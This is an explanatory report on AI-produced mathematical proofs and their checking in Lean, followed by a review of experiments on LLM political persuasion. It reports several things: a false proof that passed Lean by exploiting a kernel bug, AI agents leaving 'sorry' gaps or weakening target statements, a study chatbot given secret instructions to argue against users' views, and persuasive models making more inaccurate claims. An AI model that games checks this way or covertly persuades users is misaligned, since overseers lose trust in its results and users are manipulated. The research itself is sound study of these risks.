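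Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, calls October 6 one of the biggest days in mathematical history in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), but notes that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. He wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, but rejects the idea that the companies should leave open problems alone. He argues that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that nobody has explained why the public would gain if AI companies refrained. He also thinks such a rule would be impossible to enforce once ordinary subscribers have equally capable models.

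Henry Wilton's response in Proofs and Prompts comes closest to answering him. Wilton regards open problems as a resource that mathematicians have built up over decades or centuries, because they give the field long-term goals and a way to measure progress. If he is right, solving many at once does some harm even when every proof is correct. Much of that harm falls on young mathematicians, since a thesis or grant proposal may depend on a problem that a company solves overnight. Henry Bradford worries that bright students will no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. These harms are real, but they seem a better reason to change how universities train and reward mathematicians than to leave theorems unproved.

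### True results that few people understand

Journal editors and conference organizers mainly worry that unsound papers will get through. The more likely harm from the October release is that sound results will take up mathematicians' attention or go unread. OpenAI withdrew the proofs known to be false within a day, and many of the others are checked in Lean, which guards against logical errors. But a Lean check doesn't explain a proof, and mathematicians need to understand proofs to use their ideas elsewhere.

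Mathematicians found some of the papers hard to read. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The release included a proof of it with Lean code. On the first evening, she wrote that the paper was so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help", with key claims scattered throughout and citations that were often irrelevant. Brendan Hassett of Brown University told The Verge that the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read.

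Wilton named three problems on the list that he cares about and said there were at least ten more. He expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said mathematicians can read work that may be wrong, wait for others to read it, or wait for a formal proof. Waiting is often sensible for each mathematician, but if all the experts on a problem wait for each other, nobody reads the paper.

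New AI results can also supersede a paper while people are still reading it. Someone who started reading the 199-page zeta paper on October 6 had about six weeks before Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls telling someone at dinner the night before not to be sure that a proof would take AI several more years. The zeta paper's methods may still be useful for other problems, but a careful reader now has reason to wonder whether any particular AI proof is worth months of work.

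People also seem to be absorbing the ideas. Outside researchers have re-proved the matrix multiplication result, and by October 10 Leech and colleagues could cite a follow-up to the zeta paper. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. He had used it in only a few unexpected places himself, and concluded that mathematicians should broaden their idea of what they do. Despite her complaints, Moshkovitz had worked out by the end of that first evening that the proof relied on a completely new kind of code, a way of representing information so that a test can detect errors.

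Xie set out to make this kind of reading easier. For each of the 38 problems in the survey, an AI system read the paper, picked out up to about three ideas that looked new, and searched for earlier versions of them. The survey also lists which steps need closer checking and which papers depend on others. One of the ideas, a lemma from a paper on simple three-layer computing circuits, has already led to a new theorem about circuits with any fixed number of layers, though Xie is leaving the proof to a separate paper.

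This is encouraging, but Xie chose the 38 problems for their prominence, and they are only a tenth of the release. Xie also warns that the judgements of novelty are provisional and that the survey does not verify the original proofs. Mathematicians have always read selectively, so it isn't alarming in itself that most of the other 334 problems have had less attention. An unread paper can still be useful to someone who only needs to know whether its theorem is true, if a formal proof exists and states the right theorem.

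Readers increasingly use AI, which makes it hard to say how much of this counts as human understanding. Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, for two central claims of the Unique Games proof, and it assembled them from different parts of the paper. This probably saved her hours. An expert like her can check the explanation against the text, but a reader who knows less may have to trust an AI system's account of an AI-written proof.

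## Computer-checked proofs and what they leave to people

Moshkovitz could test an AI system's explanation because she already knew the subject. Checking a Lean proof doesn't require that knowledge, because anyone with a computer can run the program, even if they don't follow the argument. Of the methods that might help checking keep pace with AI-written arguments, this is probably the most promising, but it replaces only part of a referee's work.

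### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file starts with definitions. *Lean*, a set of slides by the language's creator, Leonardo de Moura, defines a whole number *n* as odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. A formal statement, such as "3 is odd", follows the definitions. To prove it, the user supplies *k* = 1, and the program confirms that 2 × 1 + 1 equals 3. If the user supplies *k* = 2 instead, the program rejects the proof, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

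To prove that the square of every odd number is odd, she has to supply a formula. Multiplying out (2*k* + 1)² gives 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, so the number she needs for the square is 2*k*² + 2*k*.

Authors rarely write every elementary step. They use commands called tactics, which search for the steps automatically, and an LLM can write these commands too. Lean then assembles the complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it against fixed rules of logic. Because the kernel rejects faulty steps, an LLM's mistakes along the way do no harm, and readers don't have to trust the author, only the kernel.

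They also need to check the list of assumptions. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry", and Lean will treat that step as proved. This helps while a proof is unfinished, but it can mislead readers. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows its tick marks beside a theorem even if an earlier result it relies on still contains a "sorry". A separate command lists every assumption behind a theorem, including inherited ones. A finished proof should need only Lean's three standard axioms, and a hidden "sorry" appears in the list as an extra one.

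The same guide puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in its "malicious" category, along with files designed to deceive. The strictest check it describes uses a tool called comparator. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file, and the tool checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

The kernel itself can contain mistakes. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It contained no "sorry", but it exploited a bug in the kernel. According to the post-mortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and the developers released a fix an hour after his report. Such a bug is serious because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. A week-old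 version of an independently written checker also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug.

Still, according to a comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed Kumar's file could see the cheat in it, and so could Claude. The post announces a bet on whether a false Lean proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

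Suppose someone wants to formalise Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A number is even if it equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. If she types "every" instead of "some", a number must equal 0, 2, 4 and so on all at once to count as even. No number does, so her theorem is true only because there are no even numbers that could be counterexamples. Lean will accept a proof of a few lines, the list of assumptions will look normal, and the file will still describe the result as Goldbach's conjecture.

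This is an extreme case of misformalisation, in which the formal statement means something different from the original claim. The mathematical physicist John Baez reports a real case in which Aristotle, an AI prover made by the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of one of Erdős's problems that relied on an error in the formal statement.

Some mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Every function in Lean has a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. Division by zero, for example, gives 0. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean gives it a value there. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts that two mathematicians noticed a danger in an early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. If the assigned value had been 0, the point would have counted as a zero in the wrong place, and the formal hypothesis would have been false only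 because of Lean's convention. Others worked out that the value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point anyway.

Even very careful projects can get a theorem's statement slightly wrong. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a case from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. The theorem should bound the density of any packing inside a ball of radius *r* by π/√18 + *c*/*r*, with the same constant *c* for every packing. In 2017, a reader pointed out that the project's version let *c* depend on the packing. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant".

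### From years to hours

Until recently, formal proofs took so much work that few mathematicians wrote them. Thomas Hales announced his proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, and a panel of referees could say only that they were "99% certain" that it was correct. Hales began a formal version in 2003 and finished in 2014. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard started a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem.

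AI systems were still unreliable at formalising mathematics in the spring of 2026. In May, Meta claimed in a paper to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the paper was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In June, Tao said that AI was finishing tasks for a number-theory project within hours. A few weeks earlier, the same kind of task had taken weeks for volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026).

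Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in early September. Its agents wrote about 13 million lines in about 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Outside experts agreed that the proof worked. By November 9, the company could do the same job in 30 hours.

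The startup Axiom Math also used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About a hundred mathematicians had published the original proof in hundreds of articles, and no referee had ever read all of it. The mathematicians announced the proof as complete in 1983, but one gap remained until 2004, and closing it took more than 1,200 further pages.

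Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers that specialists had relied on for decades. The mathematicians had been right about the theorem but had missed many errors in its proof. Quanta Magazine found independent experts satisfied with Axiom's work, including Johan Commelin, who directs a leading formalisation effort. By November 10, mathematicians also had a formal proof of a theorem that Harald Helfgott had announced in 2013, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument runs to more than 500 pages.

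Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, the Riemann hypothesis had no human proof when Alpöge released his 17 million lines of Lean on November 20. He released them with a four-page note instead of a paper, because he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. As Fukui recounts, within a day dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, had certified both the proof and the statement. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

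Alpöge's proof is the strongest evidence that computers can check machine-written proofs. It was far too long for anyone to referee, but people with ordinary skills and a computer could confirm it in a day. Five days later someone posted a version about 150 times shorter.

### How often the statements are wrong

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) measured how well specialists translate theorems into Lean. Over ten months, the team wrote formal statements, without proofs, for the main results of 50 papers from the Annals, one of the best mathematics journals. They reviewed every statement by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes.

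In 11 of the 50 translations, the AI audits found mistakes that the specialists had missed in their own review. For 7 other papers, the audits showed that the published theorem was false as written because an assumption was missing. Most of these omissions were trivial. One theorem fails when *n* is 2, another may fail when a quantity *T* is exactly 1, and a third needs a set to contain at least one element. A mathematician reading the paper would supply such conditions automatically, but in Lean someone has to write them down.

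These results are encouraging for the use of AI as a checker, since the models caught mistakes that careful people had missed, and nobody has found another since the release. They also suggest that specialists get about one statement in five wrong before such an audit. The error rate could be higher for harder material. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers by how hard their theorems would be to state in Lean. Of the 50 they translated, 36 came from the easiest of five levels and none from the two hardest.

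A larger collection of open problems, Formal Conjectures, held 3,604 formal statements in early October 2026 and had needed 511 corrections of this kind. If each correction was to a different statement, 14% of the collection had been wrong at some point. Other statements may still be wrong, so an AI system that solves a problem from such a list may only have found a mistake in the statement, as happened with the Erdős problem.

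Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, tested whether AI systems can find these mistakes on their own. They used 197 statements from 18 Lean projects, and 110 of the statements differed in meaning from their sources. The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% correctly. Its two reported scores imply that it missed 18 of the 110 wrong statements and wrongly flagged 16 of the 87 correct ones.

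Suppose a collection has 1,000 statements and 14% are wrong. At those rates, the model would flag about 275 statements, including 117 of the 140 wrong ones. People would have far less to read, but the other 23 wrong statements would go unflagged. The true error rates may differ, because GPT-6 Astra supplied most of the reference answers, and a person decided only the cases it was unsure about.

Qiu and colleagues also give an example from OpenAI's October release. One manuscript concerns a two-dimensional geometric object, but the formal version omits the requirement that it be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation, but a reader who saw only that the paper had a Lean proof would not know about it.

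A count of accepted proofs can mislead in a similar way. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that a project can pass Lean's check while its central theorem still depends on a "sorry". *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a submission in which the kernel had accepted 21 supporting theorems, but none contributed to the main result, which remained unproved.

AI agents may not look for wrong definitions unless someone asks them to. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, replayed the history of nine Lean projects and told three models to "take the next step" at each point. Depending on the model, 59% to 92% of the passages the agents edited contained a "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof, compared with 19% for the humans. A wrong definition has no such marker. But these models were older than those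 in the Annals audit, where agents did well once people told them to search for mistakes.

*(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) sensibly recommends that people approve the target statements before an agent starts work, so that it can't make its task easier by changing them. Alpöge's proof met this standard without special effort because he used the version of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had put into Mathlib years earlier.

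### AI systems that read ordinary proofs

Mathematicians still write most proofs in prose, and AI systems can check those too, though without Lean's guarantee. OSVerify divides the work between two agents. The first splits a proof into parts and lists possible errors. The second examines each suspected error separately and decides whether it is real and whether it is serious. This follows the way human referees work, and it uses the fact that confirming an error is easier than finding one.

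*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, by one of OSVerify's developers, compares OSVerify with simpler methods that use the same, deliberately weak model. The table gives the share of wrong proofs that each method rejected when limited to rejecting at most 5% of correct ones.

| Method | University competition problems | A second, harder set | First Proof's problems |
|---|---|---|---|
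| One request to the model | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 attempts | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |

The zeros mean that a single request could meet the 5% limit only by passing everything. OSVerify was clearly better, but with this weak model it still accepted about 25 of the 59 wrong answers to First Proof's problems.

Using stronger models, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of the eleven OpenAI preprints it examined. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after revision, so the theorems were better than the write-ups, but a reader can still spend days trying to make sense of a faulty step. A Lean proof wouldn't solve this problem, because Lean doesn't check the accompanying prose.

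OSVerify also found an error in an early draft about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, after twelve rounds of checking by other AI systems had found nothing. If each round had an independent 20% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only 7% of the time. More likely, the systems tended to miss the same errors, so the later rounds added little. OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than some of the models that missed the error, so it probably succeeded because of its method.

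A developer who also co-authored the Manin paper chose to report these successes, but didn't report how many false alarms people had to examine. Fixing one error also doesn't rule out others. In another AI-assisted manuscript, OSVerify found a major error, GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof again.

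### Is proof a social process?

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, doubting it, simplifying it, teaching it and using it. They were criticizing the formal verification of computer programs, which produced long, mechanical proofs that nobody would want to read. They said such proofs could never earn the same trust without readers.

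DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply this argument to OpenAI's October release, which they call "industrial pollution". They object first that a formal proof depends on definitions that people may have got wrong. Euler's formula says that for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers.

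Misformalisation shows that this objection is sound in general, but the Euler example is partly evidence against it. Euler's formula is false under the loose definition, so Lean would have rejected every proof of it, and the failed attempts might have exposed the missing condition much sooner. A formal check gives warning of a poor definition if it makes the statement false, but not if it makes the statement too easy to prove.

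DeMillo and Lipton also doubt the software. A Lean user has to trust the kernel, the program that compiled it and the operating system. If one false statement entered a shared library, people could use it to prove anything. The Collatz episode shows that this can happen, but also that people can find and repair a fault quickly. Running several independent checkers reduces the risk further. DeMillo and Lipton predicted that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but that is hard to defend after Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis.

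Their best point is that even if the software and definitions were perfect, an unreadable proof would tell mathematicians only that the theorem is true and give them no ideas to use elsewhere. They suggest that AI companies choose one good result, send someone to explain it at a mathematical society's meeting, and let the audience ask questions.

But that single bit can be very useful. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop that condition from all of them without understanding Alpöge's proof. Fukui replies that refereeing has always combined several jobs. A referee judges whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what the author claims, whether the result matters and whether others can understand it, and the decision to publish also affects who gets credit. Lean checks whether the argument is correct, but only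 partly checks whether it proves what the author claims.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long paper on an old puzzle about 3-by-3 magic squares, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. He claimed that no such magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to search for the error that such papers almost always contain, and advised him to formalise the proof with AI coding agents. Fukui had never used the proof assistant Lean, but after some months he found the gap. He had assumed that an expression that is not itself a perfect square never takes a square value. The expression *t*² + 1 is a counterexample, since it equals 1, which is a square, when *t* is 0.

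This is encouraging for journals that are short of referees, because the reviewer spent little time and the author did the checking himself, with a program that would have checked a professor's proof the same way. The work took him months with the AI agents of early or mid-2026, and newer ones would probably be faster.

Fukui largely agrees with the 1979 paper about understanding. He writes of an "understanding debt" because mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but cannot yet use the ideas behind the proof. Three days after the certification, a group proposed a public project to write a version that people can read. In 1979 this social process was the only way to decide whether a proof was correct, but here it began after the proof had been certified.

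### Who judges what a proof means?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that the shortage has moved from checking to "adjudication", by which they mainly mean judging whether a formal statement expresses the question mathematicians asked. They compare two OpenAI releases.

The first concerns the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had found arrangements with many more pairs than he conjectured. The same day, Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and other mathematicians posted a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves, and traced its main ideas to earlier work. Other mathematicians accepted the result within weeks.

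In August, OpenAI published ten more results, all with Lean proofs that used only the standard axioms and contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. One was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much of a group's structure survives in an algebra built from it. Within a day, a critic claimed that the groups in the counterexample lacked a property that the conjecture requires. Four weeks later, people were still arguing, and some had asked LLMs which side was right.

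The obstacle was checking the definitions, not the length of the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proof but only 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. The Connes statement has 223 lines, which the right person could read in an afternoon. But OpenAI's files contained 218 definitions of their own, often for ideas that already had standard definitions in the field, and someone had to compare each with its usual meaning. For the Connes result, that takes a specialist in the subject who also reads Lean. In its records, OpenAI describes the files as "agent-reviewed" and doesn't mention a human expert.

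OpenAI reported a computing cost of under $2,000 for each of these problems, so a company could produce 500 such results for under $1 million in computing. If a specialist needed three days to judge each statement, judging all 500 would take 1,500 working days. Formal proofs used to come from the same small group of people who could judge them, which kept the number of proofs in line with the time available to judge them, but AI has removed that limit on production.

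The Connes case is weaker evidence than it seems. Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean has checked that the groups have it, and the critic can be right only if Lean made an error. The other definitions still need a specialist's judgement. By November, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* listed the result as a disproof and mentioned a complaint about credit but none about correctness. The comparison also rests on two cases from one company, and the unit-distance problem is much easier to explain than the Connes problem, so more people could help.

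There is a stronger general argument that people must still check whether a formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with some 230,000 lines of Lean, and researchers again disputed whether the formal statement captured the question. The physicists who examined the Yang–Mills proof found that OpenAI's test theorem was too weak. Alpöge's theorem was easier to check for meaning because Mathlib already contained the definitions. But Browning and colleagues list whole branches of geometry and number theory whose theorems often cannot be stated with Mathlib's current definitions.

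Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no program could take over this judgement. To check that a formal statement matches an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would have to judge that version too. This proves that a formal guarantee is impossible, but not that an AI system's opinion about meaning must be worse than a specialist's. In the Annals audit, the AI systems found mistakes that specialists had missed. The proposal that journals name and, if possible, pay the person who read the formal statement seems sensible either way.

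### Why most sciences have no equivalent of Lean

Lean works because mathematicians can write down everything that a theorem depends on. A claim that low vitamin D causes depression also depends on who took part in the study, how researchers measured depression and which analyses they left out. A formal proof could confirm that a conclusion follows from a table of numbers, but not whether someone made up the numbers.

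According to Fukui, the nearest equivalent to a computer-checked proof in medicine and the social sciences is publishing data and code so that a machine can repeat the analysis. This would expose wrong calculations and figures that don't match the data, but it would do little about the formulaic papers on the US health survey, because repeating a calculation doesn't reveal how many others the author tried first.

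Software is closer to mathematics, because a program can prove that code meets a written specification. People still have to decide whether the specification describes the safety or secrecy they want. One of OpenAI's August results concerns a problem that underlies encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Its formal statement introduces 40 definitions, including one for what makes a problem hard. Kallel and El Louadi advise having such a specification reviewed before anyone relies on the certificate.

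Physicists and economists can use Lean to check proofs about their models, but they need observations to find out whether a model describes the world. In politics, people often disagree about the premises, and no program can settle which ones a voter should accept.

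## Experiments on AI persuasion

A voter who reads an argument about immigration or tax has to judge it herself, because she can't run it through a program like Lean, and she will rarely check most of the facts in it. Researchers have therefore run many experiments in which an LLM tries to change people's minds.

The experiments bear on three separate questions: whether AI arguments change opinions, whether the changes bring people closer to the truth, and whether a public that hears many such arguments reasons worse. Most test only whether opinions change. They measure how far people move towards the side that the researchers assigned to the AI, regardless of whether that side is correct.

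### What makes an LLM persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest study, in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation. It averaged 9.4 percentage points across the conditions tested. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

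The table shows how much various changes added to the effect.

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message to read | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (two open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
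| Ten times as much computing in the model's basic training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model to pick the draft reply it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little computing power could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, even if large companies put limits on theirs.

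Tailoring messages to the individual, which many people had feared most, made little difference to their persuasiveness, and Argyle et al. (2025) found the same. But in their experiments, a conversation was hardly more persuasive than a single generic message, so the advantage of conversation may depend on the model and the topic.

Most of the changes that worked best made the model state more checkable factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. Techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive.

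The same changes tended to make the claims less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model and method would move people by 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. In the average condition, the AI made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. So a person talking to the most persuasive systems would get about 15 accurate claims instead of 5, but also 6 or 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1.

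The false claims may be a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. The number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Training models to copy successful conversations made their claims more accurate without making the models less persuasive, so the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is not inevitable.

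An LLM with web search rated the accuracy of the 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But any claim that scored above 50 out of 100 counted as accurate, which is a lenient standard.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven later models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes experiments in which a six-minute chat moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. That is still considerably more than a campaign's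 video advertisement usually does.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Advertisements are easy to out-persuade, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI.

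The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a non-political chat.

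| Persuader | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

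The AI's advantage came from its speed, which let it say far more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters needed 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Per message, these models were about as persuasive as a champion debater. The experiment's rules increased the AI's advantage somewhat, because people could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, both of which a real campaigner can do.

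A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims come to more than two a minute, which is faster than anyone can check them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that definition, 37 honest claims would still count as persuasion, but the listener has little practical chance to inspect them.

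Listeners could hardly tell accurate information from inaccurate information. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. These are false acceptances by listeners who had only their own judgement to check the claims.

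In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for this charity for seven years, but its canvassers might do better face to face than by text. Giving away part of a small bonus is also much easier than signing up for a monthly donation.

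Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found that GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of its effect after one month. A conversation shortly before an election could therefore matter much more than one many months earlier.

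### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All these participants had agreed to a conversation and were being paid by researchers to have it. To change an opinion in ordinary life, an argument has to reach someone and then convince them, but most experiments guarantee that it reaches them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between these two steps when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning.

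A field experiment removed that guarantee. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

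Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a 1.6-point shift away from the position argued for to a 3.7-point shift toward it.

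The hidden arguments reached few people at first. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered the subject, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

But low exposure explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who saw an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people who saw one because of the instructions, still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. So low exposure accounts for a factor of about two, and the weakness of the hidden arguments for a factor of about five. The hidden arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation,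 compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect had probably faded by the time of the final survey.

Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would probably lose more users, and outsiders could detect the change by regularly asking it the same questions.

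This makes it less likely that a company could quietly change a country's opinion by editing its chatbot's instructions, but a small average effect can still decide a close election. If 40% of voters use one chatbot and it moves 1% of them from one side to the other, one side gains 0.4 points and the other loses 0.4, so the margin changes by 0.8 points. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people already have firm views, and they chose basic income partly because most people don't have firm views on it.

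A campaign could get the same immediate result by persuading about one user in 21 to have an open conversation, since 21 points for about 5% of people averages 1 point for everyone. But it is hard to find people who will spend the time. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. That is still 500,000 in every 100 million, but the people who start these conversations probably care about politics already and are harder to persuade.

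Some features of the field experiment may have inflated the chatbot's effect, and others may have reduced it. Participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would usually have. But they had used it for only a month beforehand and knew they were in a study. The researchers also relied on written instructions to a standard model. Adding a second model to choose the most persuasive draft of each reply, which increased persuasion in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments, might have had a larger effect.

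Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI persuasion worked as well outside studies as it does inside them, we should see the results by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He finds no evidence of such results. This gives his argument some support, but a shift of one or two percentage points would be very hard to detect in an election with many other influences. Campaigns have also only recently begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

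### Persuading people of true and false things

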